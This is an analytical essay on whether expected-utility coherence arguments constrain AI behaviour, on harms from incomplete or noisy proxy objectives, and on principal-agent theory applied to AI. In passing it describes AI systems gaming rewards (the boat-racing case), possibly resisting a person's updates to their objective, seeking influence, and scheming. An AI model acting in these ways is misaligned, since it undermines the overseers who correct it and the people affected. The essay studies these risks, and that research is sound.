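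A second version also covers what the agent would have done in other circumstances. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its action after every possible history. Let U(*h*, *a*) be 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy receives utility 1 at every step.

Giving the agent 1 for each step that follows its policy and 0 for each step that doesn't, then adding these up, goes wrong if the agent can affect how long it runs. Suppose the policy is to switch itself off at step one and, if it is still running, to type the letter A until step ten. Switching off gets 1. Staying on gets 0 at step one and then 1 for each of the next nine steps, so it has a higher total even though the agent switches off. The fix is to give 0 for every step after the first departure from the policy.

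One of Shah's examples is a robot that just twitches, because a random number generator controls its motors. If it breaks down on Tuesday, the utility function that fits its behaviour assigns 1 to a history in which it breaks down on Tuesday. A robot whose utility increased with the amount it twitched would have a reason to protect its power supply and to stop people from switching it off. The random robot does neither, although it also maximises expected utility.

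The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks the model should be able to fit any behaviour. He argues that for any behaviour, we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in just that way.

### What the construction refutes

Shah was rebutting roughly this argument. An AI much more capable than us won't have inconsistencies in its preferences that we can spot, since it could spot and fix them too. We should therefore model it as an expected utility maximiser. Expected utility maximisers are dangerous, so the AI will be dangerous. The twitching robot is a counterexample to the claim that expected utility maximisers are dangerous. Shah argues that people have shown only goal-directed behaviour to be dangerous, and that coherence alone doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour.

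He also considers an AI in a deterministic world that it can predict perfectly. The AI has no use for probabilities, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require little more of it than transitivity. The usual arguments for AI risk should still work in that world, but deriving a catastrophe from transitivity is implausible.

Shah suggests seeing the theorem as a way to shorten the description of an agent's choices. With ten outcomes, listing the agent's choice from every pair takes 45 entries, while a ranking takes ten. Once the agent can also choose between lotteries over these outcomes, there are infinitely many pairs, but the theorem shows that ten numbers still determine every choice. However, the theorem does not restrict what those numbers are, and worries about AI are mostly about which outcomes get high numbers.

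The construction doesn't show that advanced AI will be safe, or that it won't have goals. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems. He also expects a system that contains an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple. An agent with goals can still use the theorem as advice on pursuing them under uncertainty. Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that incoherent agents face pressure to become coherent. That claim is about incentives, so it needs to be assessed separately.

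### The Allais choices with coarse and fine outcomes

The Allais choices show the same freedom on a small scale. With outcomes described only as sums of money, taking the certain \$2,400 in the first choice and the shot at \$2,500 in the second requires

0.34 × U(\$2,400) > 0.33 × U(\$2,500) + 0.01 × U(\$0)

and also its reverse. Now treat "nothing, after giving up a certain \$2,400" as an outcome of its own, with utility D. Only the first requirement changes, because the second choice never included a certain \$2,400:

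0.34 × U(\$2,400) > 0.33 × U(\$2,500) + 0.01 × D.

Suppose \$2,400 has utility 10, \$2,500 has 10.4, and getting nothing has 0 when the person hasn't given up a certain \$2,400. Let D be the utility of getting nothing when she has. The second preference fits these numbers because 3.4 is less than 3.432, and the first fits them if D is below −3.2. So a person with these utilities will make both choices if she minds that loss enough.

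The finer description still makes predictions if it stays fixed. If D is −10 and this person can choose between a certain \$2,400 and a gamble that pays \$2,500 or nothing, she should take the gamble only if her chance of winning is at least about 98%. Without the regret, about 96% would be enough.

But the axioms don't require the description to stay fixed. If her taste for money may change from minute to minute, her responses to two offers a minute apart can never conflict. The contradiction also depends on the same sums appearing in both choices. It disappears if the sums differ by a penny and she may value £1 and £1.01 quite differently.

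In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, rather go mountaineering than stay at home, and rather stay at home than visit Rome. His preferences stop being circular if "staying at home when offered Rome" and "staying at home when offered mountaineering" are different outcomes. Redescribing outcomes in this way can remove any circle, so transitivity no longer rules out any preferences. Schwarz reports that Broome would separate two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Among the stricter critics Schwarz describes, Lara Buchak opposes what she calls global redescriptions, and Jean Baccelli and Philippe Mongin oppose all redescription.

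Mongin (2019) argues from the history of the paradox that Allais was concerned with how a rational person would choose, and so was making a normative argument. If that's right, the choices challenge the independence axiom, and a modeller who splits outcomes to preserve the axiom needs an independent reason for the split. With people, we can often find one, because most of us agree that regret matters and the colour of a lottery ticket doesn't. We have no such shared understanding with an AI system. It might care about the colour of the ticket, and we can't use Broome's rule to find out whether it does.

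### Whether known probabilities are enough

Some defenders of the theorem reply that known probabilities constrain an agent's choices whatever its utility function is, which is correct for a fixed set of outcomes. Suppose an agent ranks B above A and A above C, and prefers A for certain to a coin toss between B and C. It must then prefer a coin toss between A and C to a lottery with a 25% chance of B and a 75% chance of C. If B has utility 1 and C has utility 0, A's utility must be above 0.5, so the coin toss between A and C has an expected utility above 0.25, which is the lottery's. An agent that prefers the lottery isn't maximising the expected value of any utility function over A, B and C.

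Commenters on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a post that distinguishes several claims people make about utility functions and AI, dispute how much this matters. One objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. An agent that violates independence can lose money by paying to make a swap and then to reverse it, but the loss is certain only if the stated odds are right. He compares this to the 1990s collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which taught traders that profits that depend on a statistical model aren't guaranteed. He prefers theorems that derive an agent's probabilities from its choices.

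Another commenter answers that one trusted source of chance, such as a well-tested coin, is enough to infer an agent's probabilities from its preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, and is indifferent between getting A with 60% probability and getting A if it rains, with B otherwise in both cases. Then it assigns rain a probability of 60%. The objector agrees that this works where it applies, but says that it requires an agent with separate mechanisms for estimating probabilities and making decisions, which not every system has.

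Neither position helps against Shah's construction. The prediction about A, B and C requires A to be the same outcome in both choices. If outcomes are complete histories, getting A today and getting A tomorrow after turning it down today are different outcomes, so an agent can value them differently.

### Smooth preferences over lasting resources

To get predictions from the model, a modeller has to decide in advance which utility functions to allow. *When do utility functions constrain?*, an Alignment Forum post by Hoagy, explores how to do this. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* cites Hoagy's post for the point that an unrestricted utility function specifies nothing about an agent's actions.

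The simplest restriction in the post is to sort possible futures into a short list of outcomes, such as being alive in 20 years, and treat every decision as a lottery over that list. Hoagy wants a more expressive theory. After considering linear functions and some other shapes, he leans towards allowing only smooth preferences over a few resources that persist and keep roughly the same value over time. This fits the usual picture of a maximiser, such as a hospital that spends its budget to save as many lives as it can. It excludes someone whose taste for money reverses every minute, and it seems to exclude someone who loves £1, hates £1.01 and loves £1.02.

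However, a smooth utility function can still fit any consistent ranking of a finite list of sums, because we can draw a smooth curve that gives each sum whatever height we like. Even the preference about £1.01 fits a smooth curve with a very narrow dip. The same is true of polynomials, which Hoagy also considers. To predict choices between sums of money, a modeller needs a further restriction, such as a limit on how steep the curve can be compared with its overall range, or the assumption that more money is always better.

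Hoagy also gives an example in which a function that is far from smooth does constrain behaviour. Suppose an agent values a fraction only by its denominator in lowest terms, and prefers larger denominators. It likes 5/9 better than 3/4 and exactly as much as 1/9. A tiny change in the fraction can change the denominator enormously, since 1/2 has denominator 2 and 501/1000 has denominator 1,000. If the fractions were bank balances and the agent earned and spent money in the ordinary way, knowing its preference would tell us very little about what it would do. But if it has 1/4 and can multiply that by 2, 1/3 or 5/7, the results are 1/2, 1/12 and 5/28, so every agent that prefers larger denominators will multiply by 5/7.

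Hoagy concludes that the agent's options matter as well as the shape of its utility function. A class of utility functions constrains an agent only if its available actions change its attainable utility, the highest expected utility it can still reach, under every function in the class. If the class contains only goals that more money would help with, burning a banknote lowers attainable utility for all of them, so we can predict that the agent won't do it. A rock can do so little that the condition fails for any broad class of functions. The condition also fails if the class includes a function that gives every outcome the same utility, because that function makes every action optimal, so the modeller has to exclude it explicitly.

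The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the class has two utility functions, one that values going left and one that values going right. Each move changes what the agent can attain under the function that values the other move. But each move is best under one of the functions, so the class rules out neither. A prediction also requires the same action to be worse under every function in the class. A looser approach requires this only for most of the functions, so it needs some way of counting them. One way is permutation symmetry, the assumption that swapping utilities between outcomes leaves a function's probability unchanged.

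### Utility over world states

Another way to restrict the model is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment. Yudkowsky's examples of incoherence seem to assume this. In one, an agent pays \$50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, \$50 to go on to Berkeley and \$50 to return to San Francisco, spending \$150 to end up where it began. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, notes that this is incoherent only if utility depends on states. An agent whose utility depends on whole histories may prefer to make the round trip.

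Restricting utility to states excludes the taste for round trips, and also Shah's function as long as the state contains no record of past actions. But it excludes goals that seem reasonable too. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. Nobody can tell from the state of the world at a single moment whether she has succeeded, because records disappear and people can forge them. Someone who wants to keep their promises also cares about more than the present state. If the laws of physics are reversible, a complete microscopic description of the present does contain the past, but then a utility function over states can express any preference that one over histories can.

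Even without such a description, the restriction rules out fewer agents than it seems to. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is older and remembers the journey, so it hasn't returned to the same state and hasn't contradicted itself. People ignore differences like these. If you refuse an ice cream and then accept the same offer a second later, we'd call your preferences inconsistent, even though you now remember refusing. But the axioms allow an agent to care a great deal about that memory.

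Uncertainty makes it even harder to show that an agent isn't maximising utility. We usually can't infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, and any finite sequence of actions can be rational given strange enough initial beliefs.

Ngo concludes that coherence is meaningful only relative to the features of the world that people consider important, and that the mathematical arguments don't support a claim of that kind. He prefers to predict behaviour using goal-directedness, which is an explicitly subjective concept. In a later note, he says he is no longer confident that his definitions of coherence over states and over histories are useful, but he stands by the broad argument.

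One attempt to save the coherence argument treats two histories as the same outcome if no process that shapes agents is likely to distinguish them. Nobody selects robots for twitching in one particular random sequence, so all such sequences count as the same outcome, and no utility function can single out the one that occurred. But a function that assigns 1 to useless twitching in general and 0 to everything else still fits the twitching robot. To exclude that function too, we'd need to assume something about which outcomes agents end up valuing.

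Defenders have a reason for such an assumption. Training that grades an AI system on its results will penalise strategies that go round in circles, so a preference for doing so is unlikely to survive. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to care about results, but it depends on how people train them and not on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

### Simplicity

A modeller can instead require that the utility function have a short description, or that treating the system as a maximiser shorten the description of what it does. To predict the twitching robot, we could write a program that prints "twitch" over and over, or one that simulates the world, works out the consequences of every movement and picks the movement that a suitable utility function ranks highest. The second program would be much longer and no more accurate. Treating a strong chess program as a maximiser does help,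 since most of us will predict its moves better by asking what would win the game than by working through its code by hand.

The justification is the usual scientific preference for theories that compress the data. Real systems are also likely to be fairly simple, because a table listing an arbitrary response to every possible history would be larger than the universe.

A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* objects that human values are complex, so requiring a simple utility function would exclude humans. This is a good objection to a fixed limit on complexity, but a weaker one to the comparative test, because a complicated utility function can still be shorter than a list of everything a person does.

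If the comparative test asks which description works best for a given observer, the answer depends on what that observer knows. Shah points out that many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop wants something, but this gives them no reason to fear that it will take over the world. Comparing the lengths of programs instead removes the observer but makes the result depend on the programming language. Changing the language shifts the comparison by at most a constant, though that constant might be large enough to decide a close case. Finding out whether a proposed AI is best described as a maximiser may also require working out its behaviour in so much detail that we could check directly whether it would deceive us.

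### Counterfactual behaviour

The last proposal is to fit the utility function to everything the system would do, including in situations that never arise. For software, we can often get this richer evidence by changing the situation and running the program again. Critics of Shah argued that his construction works less well against such evidence, and he agreed that the model isn't vacuous if we have this evidence.

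How much evidence about counterfactual behaviour helps depends on what we hold fixed. Suppose a coding agent repairs a bug on line 40. A utility function that gives 1 to editing line 40 fits what it did. If the bug were on line 70 instead, that function would predict that the agent edits line 40 again, while a function that counts passing tests would predict that it edits line 70. If the agent edits line 70, we can reject the first function. But we could also keep it by adding a clause about line 70, and then a clause for every other line. The policy version of Shah's construction is a complete list of such clauses, so knowing the full policy doesn't refute it. The weakness of such a list is that we take each clause from a case we have already observed, whereas the function that counts passing tests also covers cases we haven't tried. Evidence about counterfactual behaviour therefore can't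 exclude much unless we also prefer simpler functions or fix how outcomes are described.

For a particular system, it is often easy to choose how to describe outcomes. For a bacterium searching for food, energy is an obvious resource, and we can ask whether the bacterium wastes any. If it does, we have learned something about the bacterium or about the evolutionary pressures on it. Shah accepts that the theorems have content in cases like this, but he objects to using them to draw conclusions about a future AI when all we know about it is that it is intelligent.

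## What happens when the objective leaves something out

*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) argues that if a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the outcome may be very bad for them. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold.

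Russell is right to say "often", because a maximiser moves a variable only if that helps its objective. A robot that maximises cups of coffee has no reason to repaint the kitchen. A system that maximises a computer's speed will keep the room at a moderate 18 degrees if the computer runs fastest at that temperature. Variables go to extremes when moving them further in one direction keeps freeing something that the objective can use. If a city planner's objective counts only homes, the best plan has no parks, because every hectare of park could hold more homes.

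### A model in which everything competes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a world in which everything people value competes for resources. A person wants a robot to improve the world, but can tell it about only some of the things she cares about. The state of the world, *s*, is a list of L numbers called attributes. Her true utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A state is possible only if C(*s*) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Once this constraint binds, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

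The robot's proxy objective depends on only J of the L attributes, where J is less than L. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually gets the proxy as high as it can go. The results hold for any algorithm that does this.

Theorem 1 is that if the proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it mentions, and the world settles into a final state, then every unmentioned attribute ends up at its floor. To see why, suppose an unmentioned attribute were above its floor in the final state. The robot could lower it slightly, loosening the constraint enough to raise a mentioned attribute. That would increase the proxy, which doesn't depend on the attribute that fell, so the robot wouldn't have stopped there.

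This is a precise version of Russell's claim. The proof uses maximisation and competition for a shared resource, and doesn't require any function to be smooth or concave. But it doesn't establish how bad the final state is, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that that state may not even be worse than the alternatives.

Theorem 2 is about the size of the loss. Its condition is that for every utility level *u*, the set of feasible states with true utility of at least *u* is compact, when we ignore the floors. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. The theorem is that this condition holds if and only if the following is true:

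If a continuous and strictly increasing proxy omits an attribute *k*, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to any given level *u* or lower, provided that the floor on *k* is low enough. How low the floor must be can depend on *u*, the proxy and *k*.

To prove that the condition leads to harm, we consider the feasible states with true utility of at least some level *u*. By the extreme value theorem, one of them has the highest proxy score. Lowering attribute *k* a little from that state makes room to raise a mentioned attribute. If the floor on *k* is low enough to allow this, the new state has a higher proxy score than any state with true utility of at least *u*. A robot that maximises the proxy must therefore end up with true utility below *u*. Conversely, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the condition fails, a robot can maximise some proxy while true utility keeps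 returning to some fixed level.

We choose *u* first, and how low the floor must be depends on that choice. The theorem therefore implies that for any loss we name, a robot will cause it in a world where the floor is low enough. But in any particular world the floors are fixed, and true utility can't fall below its value when every attribute is at its floor, so the theorem doesn't imply that a robot in a given world will make things arbitrarily bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's summary, that optimising an incomplete proxy eventually leaves the person "arbitrarily worse off", is easy to misread as this stronger claim.

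### How much the person loses

Suppose there are two attributes with *s*₁ + *s*₂ = 10, the world starts at (5, 5), and the proxy counts only *s*₁. Theorem 1 implies that the robot lowers *s*₂ to its minimum. The table gives the result for two possible true utility functions.

| Floor on *s*₂ | Final state | Utility if U = ln *s*₁ + ln *s*₂ | Utility if U = *s*₁ + *s*₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (no change) | (5, 5) | 3.22 | 10 |
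| 2 | (8, 2) | 2.77 | 10 |
| 0.1 | (9.9, 0.1) | about 0 | 10 |
| 0.001 | (9.999, 0.001) | about −4.6 | 10 |

Under the logarithmic function, the person's utility of −4.6 at (9.999, 0.001) is the same as she would get from 0.1 of each attribute. For her, the robot's work is as bad as losing 98% of the resource and dividing the rest evenly. Her utility would fall below −10 only if the floor were below about 0.0000045.

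If true utility is *s*₁ + *s*₂, she loses nothing, even though the robot does the same thing. Theorem 2's condition fails here. If we ignore the floors, (1,000, −990) and (1,000,000, −999,990) are both feasible and both total 10, so the set of acceptable states extends to infinity.

The robot, the proxy and the constraint are the same in both cases, so the difference in harm comes from how well more of *s*₁ makes up for less of *s*₂. Under the logarithmic function, the loss grows without limit as *s*₂ approaches zero. Diminishing returns alone don't produce this. If true utility is √*s*₁ + √*s*₂ and the floor is zero, utility falls from 4.47 to 3.16, which is as bad as losing half the resource. That loss is serious, but it can't get any worse because *s*₂ can't go below zero. To get losses as large as those in the logarithmic case, the modeller has to assume that nothing can replace the missing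 attribute and that the robot can get it very close to zero. The first assumption probably holds for breathable air, but not for the colour of a kitchen.

The damage also depends on how hard the robot optimises. With a floor of 0.001, going from (5, 5) to (9.9, 0.1) raises the proxy by 4.9 and lowers the person's utility by about 3.2. Going on to (9.999, 0.001) raises the proxy by only 0.099 and lowers her utility by another 4.6. A system that stopped at 99% of the highest possible proxy score would avoid more than half the damage. An incomplete objective can even help if the world starts in a bad state. A robot that starts at (1, 9) with a floor of 2 ends at (8, 2), which raises the person's logarithmic utility from 2.20 to 2.77.

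Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to check than compactness. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase, divided by how much of the constraint the increase uses up. Theorem 2's condition holds if three things are true:

- Each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and eventually approaches zero.
- U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
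- Raising any attribute by one unit always uses up at least some fixed amount of the constraint.

In the logarithmic example the sensitivity of an attribute is 1/*s*, which approaches zero. In the linear example it is always 1.

Sensitivity is a better guide than the curvature of the utility function because curvature depends on how the attributes are measured. If we measure each attribute by its logarithm, *x* = ln *s*, the logarithmic utility function becomes *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is linear, and the constraint becomes e^*x*₁ + e^*x*₂ = 10. The world and the losses are the same, but the curvature is now in the constraint. So a modeller who wants to argue that an omission is dangerous has to defend a claim about the trade-off between attributes, not just call the utility function "concave".

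### The recommender system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks content for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of these four attributes. Because user attention and interface space are limited, the squares of the attributes can sum to at most 100. The system starts with a chronological or random ranking, under which diversity and well-being are high. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, since measuring diversity takes substantial resources and measuring well-being is extremely hard.

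Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report that optimising this proxy raises utility at first, but utility soon levels off and then falls quickly. They find that it eventually becomes negative whichever pair of attributes the designers choose.

Suppose all the floors are zero. The best possible state has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. A system that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement quality raises each to √50, or about 7.07, and leaves nothing for the other two. The total is then about 14.1, which is about 29% below the best state. This is still positive, so "negative" must refer to the change since the start. For example, if revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, the initial total is 16. It can rise to 20 as the system shifts attention towards the proxy, and then falls to 14.1, which is 1.9 below where it started. If the system had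 started with 3 of each attribute and some attention unused, the total would have risen from 12 to 14.1, so the designers would have been better off with the incomplete proxy than with no optimisation.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2. It does meet the compactness condition, but only because the constraint limits the states to a ball, which is compact whatever the utility function. Their model also requires the constraint to increase with every attribute, and a sum of squares does this only for positive values. A well-being of −5 uses up as much of the constraint as a well-being of 5, so the system gains nothing by pushing well-being below zero. However low the floors are, total well-being ends up at 14.1, and no state in the ball has a total below −20. The example therefore shows how optimisation can help at first and then do harm, but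 it doesn't show unlimited losses.

To find out whether real recommender systems do worse than this, we'd need to know how far they can reduce well-being and whether anything else they provide makes up for it, both of which the model assumes.

### Limiting impact and updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, assuming that U and C are smooth, U is concave and C is convex. Their theorems about harm don't depend on smoothness in the same way.

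One remedy is to make the robot leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. The designer then uses her true utility as the proxy, with those attributes fixed at their starting values, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. Suppose *s*₂ is the unmentioned attribute and *s*₁ + *s*₂ can be at most 10. A robot that starts at (1, 5) can use the four unused units to raise *s*₁ to 5. If it starts at (5, 5), it can't raise *s*₁, because there are no unused units and it may not take any from *s*₂.

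The robot has to hold constant many attributes that the designer couldn't list. Some researchers have tried penalising changes to the world in general, but this also discourages the changes people want the robot to make.

The other remedy is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals, or switch the robot off. This doesn't help in the worst case, because the robot might destroy an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before she can react. The best she can guarantee is a gain of zero, by switching the robot off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers an unmentioned attribute only when it must to raise the proxy.

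With an efficient robot, the person should put the attributes with the highest sensitivities into the proxy. For small enough changes, raising the proxy also raises her true utility, because the robot reduces attributes that are worth less to her, per unit of the constraint, than the ones it increases. In the logarithmic example, suppose the world starts at (2, 8). The sensitivities are 1/2 and 1/8, so she puts *s*₁ in the proxy. Her utility rises from 2.77 to 3.22 as the robot moves to (5, 5), where she should stop it. If she lets it continue to (8, 2), her utility falls back to 2.77.

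With more attributes, if a proxy can hold k of them, she can keep updating it until the k + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. She has to know which attributes matter most at each moment, including those missing from the current proxy. The robot must change the world slowly compared with how fast she reacts, and it must not stop her from updating its objective. This last requirement needs a separate argument, because an agent that maximises its current proxy may have a reason to stop her.

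Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step the proxy contains the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the robot trades between them while holding all the others constant. This requires everything that each remedy requires on its own, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that each is hard to implement.

### What economists learned from contracts

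Economists had studied similar problems in employment for decades. In a principal–agent problem, one person (the principal) gets another (the agent) to act for them, but their interests differ and the principal can't observe everything the agent knows or does. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked what the principal should do when the job has several parts and some are hard to measure.

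Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes worry that teachers will spend more time on basic skills and less on curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to the statewide tests to improve her performance rating.

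One of their results closely resembles the two-attribute example. A homeowner hires a contractor, who divides his effort between an activity she can't measure, such as attention to detail, and one she can, such as finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume the job is worthless to her if he puts no effort into the unmeasured activity. They also assume he is willing to do a certain amount of work without extra pay and doesn't mind how he divides it. If she pays a bonus for finishing on time, he puts all his effort into that and the job is worthless, whereas for a fixed wage he is willing to divide his effort as she prefers. So she should offer no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

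As in the logarithmic example, the harm comes from assuming that nothing can replace what the principal leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider activities that support each other. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, the case for rewarding test scores is stronger. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude this possibility by assuming that improving any attribute uses up the same limited resource, so their model can't represent an omitted attribute that improves as a by-product of optimising the proxy.

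The fixed wage also relies on the worker being willing to do useful work without a bonus. A pure maximiser with a constant reward function would have no reason to choose the options its designer prefers.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied the literature on incomplete contracts to AI. Contracts are usually incomplete because people can't foresee every situation, because writing more terms is costly, or because a court couldn't verify whether someone had met them. Designers of reward functions have similar difficulties, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They mention an AI system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to score well by circling around targets without finishing the race.

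Holmstrom and Milgrom's work implies that it can be better to reward a measurable goal less strongly than is possible. A designer can reward a self-driving car for speed fairly reliably, but rewarding it for making room for other drivers is much harder. A strong reward for speed may overwhelm a weak and unreliable one for cooperation.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also ask why incomplete contracts between people usually work. Suppose you pay someone for each box she carries across a room, and a vase appears in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she will walk around the vase. The law and social norms add implied terms to the contract, and she knows she could lose money, her reputation or her job if she breaks it. A robot that maximises the number of boxes moved has no such terms in its objective.

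"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" conjectures that any robust solution to incomplete objectives will require AI systems to consult norms outside their reward functions. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, and a vase stands in its path. A fixed rule about vases wouldn't be enough, because the right action changes if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, or if the vase is sacred to the people who need the equipment. Today's language models can explain these differences well, since they have learned from a great deal of human writing. But if an agent's objective counts only boxes, knowing the norm won't change what it does, except where breaking the norm would mean moving fewer boxes.

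### Whether principal–agent theory is reassuring

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson used the same literature to argue against the AI researcher Paul Christiano's account of AI risk, in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals so effectively that people gradually lose control, and some of the systems seek influence for themselves. Hanson replied that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, which makes them as smart as possible, and still find only modest losses to the principal. He suggests that a twelve-year-old monarch probably isn't worse off with more capable advisers. He finds it plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of what agents do, and so thinks people who expect a catastrophe need to explain why AI is so different.

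One answer is that Christiano's scenario doesn't need unusually large losses within any one task. Agents can often earn more than the minimum needed to hire them, because the principal can't see everything they do. Economists call the excess an agency rent. AI systems could collect ordinary rents for a long time, and the harm might come later from how they used the wealth and influence they had accumulated. Principal–agent models usually don't cover what agents do with their earnings.

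Critics also object that the models leave out the main danger. The principal in a typical model knows every action the agent could take, while many accounts of AI accidents involve an action that nobody foresaw. Models in which the principal is less rational than the agent are also rare, and a literature search found only two. Economists could write more models with unforeseen actions, but critics expect the conclusions of such models to follow almost immediately from the assumptions. Defenders reply that the same is true of supply-and-demand models, which are still useful.

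The homeowner's case supports the critics. She avoids disaster because she knows that attention to detail matters and that she can't measure it, so she doesn't offer a bonus. If she had never thought about it, she might well have offered one, and the job would have been worthless. The losses in the literature are modest partly because the principals know what their contracts omit, so we can infer little from them about designers who don't. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model includes such omissions, but the loss in it can be zero or enormous, depending on assumptions about utility and the floors. Neither literature gives the probability that a designer will leave out something irreplaceable.

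Some critics also think principal–agent models are irrelevant to AI systems too powerful for any institution to punish, because most of these models assume that courts enforce contracts. This objection would matter for a legal agreement with an AI. But if the "contract" is the objective that the AI maximises, no court is needed to enforce it, and the worry is that the AI will follow it too literally.

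*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the theory to newer systems and argues that economists already have concepts to describe scheming, in which AI agents secretly pursue goals of their own.

### Agents that can run out of resources

An objective can also leave out losses that fall on someone else after the agent has stopped. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent whose budget rises and falls with its rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop. It can't lose more than it has left, so any further loss falls on the principal and doesn't count in the agent's total.

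In one example, an AI assistant tries to keep a user satisfied, and the user leaves if accumulated satisfaction runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always adds 1 to satisfaction. A moderate answer adds 10 with probability 0.9 and subtracts 20 otherwise, for an expected value of 7. A very detailed answer adds 10 with probability 0.95 and subtracts 100 otherwise, for an expected value of 4.5. The moderate answer is best if the assistant counts each loss in full.

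Now suppose accumulated satisfaction is 10 and one round remains. The assistant can lose at most 10, so it values the moderate answer at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and the very detailed one at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. It chooses the very detailed answer, even though a user who bears the full loss would be better off with the moderate one. It makes the same choice in the last round whenever accumulated satisfaction is below 50.

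With many rounds left, a low budget can make the assistant cautious. Suppose the rest of the conversation is worth 200 to it whichever answer it gives now, provided the user stays. The very detailed answer earns 8 more this round than asking for more detail, but it carries a 5% chance of losing the conversation, an expected loss of 10, so asking is better. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these results. Agents with large enough budgets maximise expected reward, while agents with small budgets tend to take risks near the end and avoid them when they have a long future to lose.

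The assistant maximises the expected sum of its rewards throughout. Its behaviour changes because its losses are limited and continuing has value, so its utility function need not include a preference for risk. The model does assume that the assistant plans perfectly, knows all the probabilities and has only one resource to manage.

Penalising the bad outcome more heavily doesn't solve the problem. If the loss from a very detailed answer were 1,000 instead of 100, an assistant with a budget of 10 would still count the loss as 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the principal has to reward actions that can't lead to the bad outcome. In this example, with one round left, the reward for asking for more detail would have to rise from 1 to more than 9. If every available action carried some risk of the bad outcome, no change to the rewards could rule it out.

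## What happens when the objective is measured with error

An objective can cover everything people care about and still measure it inaccurately. A company training a language model can't ask people to rate every reply, so it usually trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. The reward model will give some bad replies high scores. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure like this stops tracking the goal once someone optimises it.

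We can write an option's proxy score as V + X, where V is its true utility and X is the error. An agent that looks for high scores selects for both high V and high X, and how much of each it gets can change as selection becomes stronger.

Carlsmith sets out the usual informal argument for expecting trouble. Two slightly different utility functions may be fairly well correlated across familiar options, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger space, where the correlation breaks down. The option with the highest proxy score is then no better, on average, than a random one, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to us. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive. As stated, it would apply as much to two people with slightly different values as to a person and an AI, and it needs to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. Probability theory provides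 part of that explanation. Whether the correlation breaks down depends mainly on how common very large errors are, and on whether they are more common among bad options.

### Normal errors

Suppose an option's true utility V and the error X are independent, and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the option's score, V + X, is 6, it could be all true utility, all error, or 3 of each. The probability density of a combination is proportional to exp(−(V² + X²)/2). The sum V² + X² is 36 if one of the two contributes everything and 18 if they contribute equally, so the equal split is e⁹, or about 8,100, times as likely. The expected true utility of an option that scores 6 is 3.

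In general, with independent normal errors, expected true utility is the score multiplied by Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). If true utility had variance 1 and the errors had variance 9, a score of 6 would imply an expected true utility of only 0.6. Anyone who took the score at face value would expect ten times too much, but a higher score would still imply a higher expected true utility, however high the scores went.

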